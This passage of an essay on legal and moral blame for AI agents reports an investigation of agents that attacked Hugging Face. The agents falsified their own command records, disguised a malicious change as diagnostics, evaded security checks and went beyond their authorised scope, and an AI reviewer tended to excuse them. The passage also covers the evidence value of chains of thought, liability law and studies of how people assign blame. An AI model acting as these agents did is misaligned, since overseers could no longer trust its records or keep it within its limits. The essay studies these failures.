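One risk was that the model would cover up for the other agents. METR didn't catch it lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private projects, and had labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. The model's analysis didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second copy of the model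 review the case, and it said the first may have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, because other agents had approved the change and, for all the agent knew, the project's owner might have too.

A model that reads this charitably will tend to find excuses for an agent, which matters when the question is whether the agent has an excuse. This bias makes the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans less reliable. It weakens the finding that they knew the attack was out of scope less, since a charitable reader would be more likely to miss evidence of that knowledge than to invent it. The model also made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early graph.

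The transcripts were not wholly reliable. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, an agent had made the record show something other than what happened when it ran a command. All the examples investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to spot. People usually check what a suspect says against a record of what he did. In the altered transcripts, the record of actions was false and the chain of thought was often more accurate. After one successful test, for example, an agent wrote excitedly that the real output hadn't appeared.

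The investigators learned about this tampering only on their third and last visit. On the first two, they worked with the 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack. For the third, OpenAI provided nearly all the transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, and the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them. The fuller record changed their account of what the agents had done to conceal their cheating, without anyone looking inside the model.

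OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, so many of the published passages are paraphrases. METR says that, apart from gaps noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. One of those gaps is how OpenAI trained the main model, which could help show whether the agents had learned to treat each other's requests as orders.

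### What a chain of thought can support

All three attributions depend partly on the agents' chains of thought, which are better evidence for some of them than for others.

An agent's written reasoning is good evidence of what it was aware of. Once an agent has written that only the target server is authorised, that sentence is part of the text the model uses to produce its next step, so the information is available to it. The agent might be playing a part or considering an idea it doesn't accept. But few people would invent a thought that makes them look worse, and the agents apparently didn't expect anyone to check their reasoning. Anthropic's first account of its models' beliefs was weaker in this respect, because it relied on statements that tended to excuse the models.

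Chains of thought are weaker evidence of motive. Ezell and colleagues, citing research from 2023, warn that a model's written reasoning isn't always faithful to the reasoning that produces its actions. More recently, Claude Mythos Preview seems to have recognised the credit union test as a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. A model can write down a reason that had no effect on what it did, or act on one it never wrote down. An agent that wrote about the scorer before attacking Hugging Face might have joined the attack mainly because the others were taking part.

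Reasoning traces are weakest as evidence that an agent did not have some thought or aim. The investigators found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans, yet the agent that labelled its malicious change as temporary diagnostics seems to have chosen those words to look innocent to human readers. Agents also wrote openly about evading automatic security checks, so they weren't hiding all their bad intentions. But an agent may deceive people without writing out a plan to do it.

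Investigators also had to work out what the agents' notes meant, a task something like Davidson's radical interpretation. The notes were clipped and full of jargon the agents had made up, and the investigators sometimes had to mark words in their paraphrases as guesses.

An interpretivist can treat all this writing as more behaviour to interpret. A strict representationalist might treat a line in the chain of thought like a line in an agent's notes file, and count it as a belief if it influenced what the agent did. Both could agree on a test in which researchers take a transcript from just before an agent joined the attack, delete the sentence saying that Hugging Face was out of scope, and let the agent continue. The researchers could then do the same with the sentence about the scorer. If deleting a sentence made no difference over many runs, it probably didn't influence the agent's decision,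 though the model might still represent the same information elsewhere.

If an agent joined the attack in every run, with or without the sentence about scope, it might still have known the attack was forbidden and not cared. Internal evidence could help by showing whether the model still represented the attack as forbidden after the sentence was removed. It would add much less to the attribution about transcript checks, which the agents' behaviour already supports well.

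### What access investigators ask for

A month before its report came out, METR proposed what investigations of serious incidents should cover. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to ask which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed over time. It also wanted them to ask whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether they colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Other questions covered causes, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour or whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

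The investigation at OpenAI covered most questions about what the agents did. Its scope excluded what else they might have done and how training had produced the behaviour. Both matter for blame, because whether an agent would have stopped short of something worse is evidence of how much it cared about the people it harmed, and its training bears on whether its values were its own.

In the 2025 framework *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three types. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, choose well, or carry out a choice. The framework borrows from aviation, where investigators trace a crash back from the pilot's mistake to the conditions that made it likely.

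Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean an observable flaw in what an agent does, without implying a humanlike mental state. This lets engineers investigate without first deciding whether the agent has beliefs. But the category also includes deliberately doing something undesirable, such as manipulating a customer into buying a product. The agents' decision to attack Hugging Face would therefore count as an error in decision-making, even though many of them knew the attack was out of scope. Anyone assigning blame still has to separate knowing misconduct from honest mistakes among these errors.

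The framework does call for evidence that would help investigators. In the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, Ezell and colleagues say the model may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's, or may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They think investigators would need the model's written reasoning, detailed logs and system records to diagnose the failure properly.

The two proposals overlap, but METR's puts more emphasis on training data, while the framework goes further on access to the model's internals.

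| Access | METR's July proposal | Ezell and colleagues | The August investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Complete | Complete logs, on request | Nearly complete for the main message board |
| Running the models | All those involved | The same version and settings | Not the main model |
| Staff interviews | Yes | Not listed | Nine researchers |
| Training | Searching the data, and retraining without parts of it | Documents and records of changes | Out of scope |
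| Weights and activations | Not mentioned | Possibly, for severe incidents | No use described |

Ezell and colleagues suggest that a severe incident could justify giving investigators access to a model's internals, perhaps at the developer's premises or through a restricted connection, but they would not give every investigator this access. They also want developers to keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation needs them.

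METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. The main model is probably the most useful missing evidence about the Hugging Face agents. With it and the transcripts, investigators could rerun the agents, edit their chains of thought, and examine their activations at the moment they joined the attack. OpenAI says it encrypted the model, not that it deleted it, so those tests may still be possible.

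## Who must produce evidence, and of what kind

The people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. The client who lost three months of invoices might see even less, because the bookkeeping firm has the agent's logs and the developer has the model. The client's chances in court therefore depend on who has to produce evidence, and on what happens if nobody does.

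### What a company should keep

People who disagree about attitudes would want a company to keep different things.

| View | What to keep | Access investigators need | If nobody can look inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretivist | Everything that reached the agent, everything it did, and the exact version and settings | Permission to rerun it with changes | Judge it on reruns |
| Representationalist | The same | The weights, and tools to read and change activations | Suspend judgement, unless behaviour rules out the other explanations that matter |
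| Legal functionalist | Records of what people at the company knew, tested and decided | Documents and staff | Carry on, and hold gaps in the records against the company |
| Sceptic about AI blame | Whatever helps to find the people at fault and prevent a repeat | Depends on the fault | Carry on, since no finding would make the AI blameworthy |

The first two rows both depend on the developer keeping the model's weights. A developer doesn't have to store activations, because anyone with the weights and the full text of a session can recompute them almost exactly. Rerunning the model also requires the weights. So an interpretivist and a representationalist should both object if a developer deletes an old model soon after an incident. They disagree about how much access outside investigators need. An interpretivist could accept investigators only sending the model new prompts, but a representationalist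 would want some investigators to examine its activations.

A log is also weak evidence if the agent can edit it, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did edit logs. In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig says that oversight must come from "reliable and unmodifiable sources", not from what an agent reports about itself. The bookkeeping firm could set up its server to record every deletion somewhere the agent cannot write to.

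Suppose the developer has deleted the old weights. Courts can sometimes let a jury assume that evidence a party destroyed would have hurt that party. This seems fair to a developer that deleted the weights to avoid an investigation, but it would be unfair to the agent, which had no say in what its developer kept. The missing weights may be a reason to hold the developer liable, but they are not evidence that the agent knew the records were live, which anyone who wants to blame the agent still has to show.

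### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants in civil cases from using the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on January 1, 2026.

*AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, explains the worry behind the legislation. Autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and users can't foresee, and courts may then struggle to apply rules that depend on foreseeable harm and blameworthy conduct.

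The bar is narrow, so a defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that someone else was at fault, such as an outsider who planted the instruction to delete the records. The client must still prove its case against the firm or the developer, because the Act removes a defence without creating a new kind of liability.

None of this requires a finding about what the agent believed. If a probe and a hundred reruns all showed that the agent knew the records were live, neither company could use that finding to argue that the agent was the real culprit and that the company owed nothing. The finding might even hurt the developer, if its staff had seen earlier signs that the agent treated clients' data this way.

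The Act allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity" and doesn't define "entity", so a company might try to get round the rule by arguing that its AI agent is one. That argument probably shouldn't succeed, because accepting it would restore much of the defence that the Act removes.

### The European Union's presumptions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) does more to help claimants get evidence. It covers defective products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Member states must write its rules into national law.

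A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, let alone what the software knew or intended.

The directive would not cover the lost invoices, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. The client would have to rely on its contract or a negligence claim, which the directive does not affect. Suppose instead that a family uses the same agent to tidy a home computer, and the agent deletes ten years of photographs.

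If the family shows that their claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, rather than as a file of billions of activations. The article on disclosure doesn't mention model weights, so judges will have to decide whether the family may have an expert examine them.

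The court must presume that the agent was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to produce.
- The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

An agent that got stuck in a loop and deleted every folder has obviously malfunctioned. An agent that learned in training to delete whatever is largest is a harder case, because it did what it had learned to do. The family could still argue directly that nobody expects a tidying program to destroy their photographs. They could also use another presumption, for claimants who face excessive difficulty because of technical or scientific complexity. They would then have to show only that a defect was likely. The same presumption can cover the causal link.

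The developer can rebut all of these presumptions, and internal evidence may be most useful to it at this stage. It could try to show, for example, that its model responded sensibly to a listing that another company's software had garbled. This makes the party that has the weights pay for the research, which seems right. It also gives developers a reason to improve interpretability, though mainly the parts that help clear them.

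The disclosure rules cover only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that never kept any logs has none to disclose. It might therefore avoid the first presumption, and the family would have to rely on the one about complexity. A separate duty to keep logs would remove this advantage.

The directive is also stricter than California's Act when an outsider contributes to the harm. If an outsider's hidden instruction caused the deletion, but the agent was also defective because it was so easy to hijack, the outsider's part doesn't reduce what the developer owes the family, though the family's own carelessness may.

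A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence could make compensation depend on the state of interpretability research, because a developer might argue that no existing probe could have revealed the agent's tendency to delete large folders. But a few hundred test runs on a server full of large folders might have revealed it, and if so, the defence fails even if the developer is right about probes.

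### What lawyers and officials have said since the hacks

American lawyers who commented on the July break-ins mostly looked for fault in the companies. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that courts have never had to find a state of mind in anything that isn't human, and that he doubts they are ready to, The Straits Times reported. He said some people want companies to be strictly liable when an agent breaks out and does damage, even if they had taken every precaution. Others would ask whether the company was negligent or the escape was an accident that nobody could have foreseen. Ryan Calo's comments above suggest that this question gets easier to answer with each new incident. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, told Live Science that she doesn't think a company can avoid responsibility by saying the AI acted on its own.

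The first big lawsuit came on September 29, when a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control.

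California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

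These are only allegations. The complaint's first accusation uses the word "knowingly" to describe OpenAI's own conduct in developing the models, and what the agents knew matters much less to the case. The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. A lot could depend on which it was, because carrying on after employees saw the signs looks like recklessness, while failing to notice them looks more like negligence. The company's alerts and internal messages might settle this, but a probe can't.

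Bonta's office says it has been unable to obtain enough of that evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told NPR (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) that it has shared information constructively and that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". This reply may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. It is less helpful on foreseeability, since a lab can plan for a problem that every lab has identified.

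Australia had trouble even finding out about one incident. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending got into private files on a government website for Medicare statistics. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI didn't detect this until August, and told the government in September by writing to a public email inbox. The federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

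In October, an Australian parliamentary committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review. It plans a regulator that can test models independently and deadlines for reporting incidents, which companies can currently choose whether to disclose, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Reporting deadlines matter for evidence as well as safety, because if a victim first hears about an incident three months later, the developer may already have replaced the model and deleted the logs.

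Australian officials are also considering a crime of failing to prevent an AI from doing serious harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". The details aren't settled, but prosecutors would presumably have to prove what the company did or failed to do, not that the agent knew it was trespassing.

### Whom people blame

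Juries don't always reason as statutes require. A jury that is angry enough at the agent may be lenient toward the people who deployed it.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) had 513 Americans each read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis and rate him on scales from 1 to 7. Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, he is an employee, a company, or a robot that can make its own decisions. He either knows about the pollution or doesn't, and either a dry season makes many people ill or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed.

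Participants' judgements depended far more on whether Jarvis knew than on what kind of agent he was. They thought the act was about equally wrong whoever did it, and blamed all three versions of Jarvis much more if he had known. When the story said that the robot knew, they mostly agreed that it knew. They could have chosen a weaker description, such as "had information" or "knew" in scare quotes, but they didn't prefer these for the robot any more than for the human. They were more reluctant to say that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water. The average rating for desire rose if he had known, but stayed below the midpoint for all three versions, so people seem to distinguish knowledge from purpose in a robot much as they do in a person.

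Unlike these participants, a jury in the bookkeeping case would have to work out what the agent knew from logs and expert witnesses.

Stuart and Kneer also found that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. They call this an inverse outcome effect, because people often blame a person more when things turn out badly. They suggest that when there are real victims, people want to find a human who can answer for the harm, and so play down the robot's guilt. This would be reassuring if it holds up, but the evidence is thin. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078).

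The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* varied which party made each decision. In each story, someone's bank account gets hacked, and participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100. The table gives the average blame ratings, including two mentioned earlier in connection with hidden instructions.

| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
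| Human tells the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides by itself to seek power, and hacks accounts to get money | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells a human to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells a human to make money, and he chooses hacking | 94 | about 25 |

The first story is a case of misuse, and the next two are cases of misalignment, in which an AI pursues an aim or method that its user didn't choose. Participants blamed the AI about as much for choosing only the method as for choosing the goal too. They were also much harder on a human who followed an order to hack than on an AI that did the same. The researchers think this is because people see an AI as less free to refuse. (The reported group sizes for the first three stories add up to three more people than the researchers recruited, so the exact figures need some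 caution.)

Another experiment added the developer, who had either ignored security tests showing that the AI could attack banks or never run any. Participants gave the developer similar ratings for cause and blame in both cases. So a company that doesn't test its agents, to avoid having incriminating results to hand over, may look no better to a jury than one that ignores such results. Including the developer also lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

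The most worrying result comes from the last experiment, in which the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his average blame fell from 50 to 28, even though his conduct was the same. Participants could have given everyone a high blame rating, but naming more machines seems to have made the human look less important. A defence lawyer might get the same effect by describing every component of the bookkeeping firm's agent to a jury.

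Blaming the machine can therefore shield people from blame, though this benefit was much clearer for the user in this experiment than for developers in any of these studies. Rules like AB 316 can stop a company from using the agent's guilt as a defence, but jurors may still think about it, so judges may need to tell them that blaming one party doesn't make another less to blame.

### Brain scans in criminal trials

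Some people would avoid this danger by refusing to attribute knowledge to an AI until researchers have found that knowledge inside the system. Courts have dealt with a similar proposal about people. Herbert Weinstein, a New York advertising executive, strangled his wife in 1991. A scan showed a large cyst pressing on his brain, and his lawyers wanted to use the scan to argue that he wasn't responsible.

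The law professor Stephen Morse has argued for decades that lawyers make too much of such scans. In "Brain Overclaim Syndrome and Criminal Responsibility" (2006), he insisted that people, not brains, commit crimes. The law's tests concern how a person acted and whether he could understand and respond to reasons, and an unusual brain doesn't show that he couldn't. If a defendant plans, argues and hides evidence like anyone else, he can reason, whatever his scan looks like. Morse accepts that people have mental states and that these cause what they do, but he thinks conduct, including what people say, is usually much better evidence of those states than a brain scan.

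He allows that neuroscience might help where conduct is unclear, but points out that researchers have to test a scan on people whose behaviour already makes their condition obvious, and the court doesn't need the scan in those cases. The bookkeeping firm's probe has the same weakness.

The parallel is imperfect because juries understand people much better than they understand language models, and because researchers may steer or rerun a model but not a defendant. Both differences make internal evidence more valuable for an AI than for Weinstein. They support using this evidence to settle doubtful cases, after researchers have shown that it works on that model, but not requiring it for every claim.

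Making compensation conditional on proof of a model's internal states would badly hurt victims. Chalmers expects reliable methods for reading a model's attitudes to take decades, and the client needs to replace its invoices now. The developer would also have an interest in the research going badly, since every failed probe would give it a reason not to pay. None of the rules described here delays compensation in this way. The main risk is that arguments about what a developer could have discovered reintroduce a requirement for internal proof.

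Wrongly presuming the machine innocent until the science matures would do less damage, as long as the presumption applied only to the machine. Nobody goes uncompensated if people delay deciding whether the machine itself was to blame. But they can delay only if someone keeps the model and a full record of the inputs it received that afternoon.
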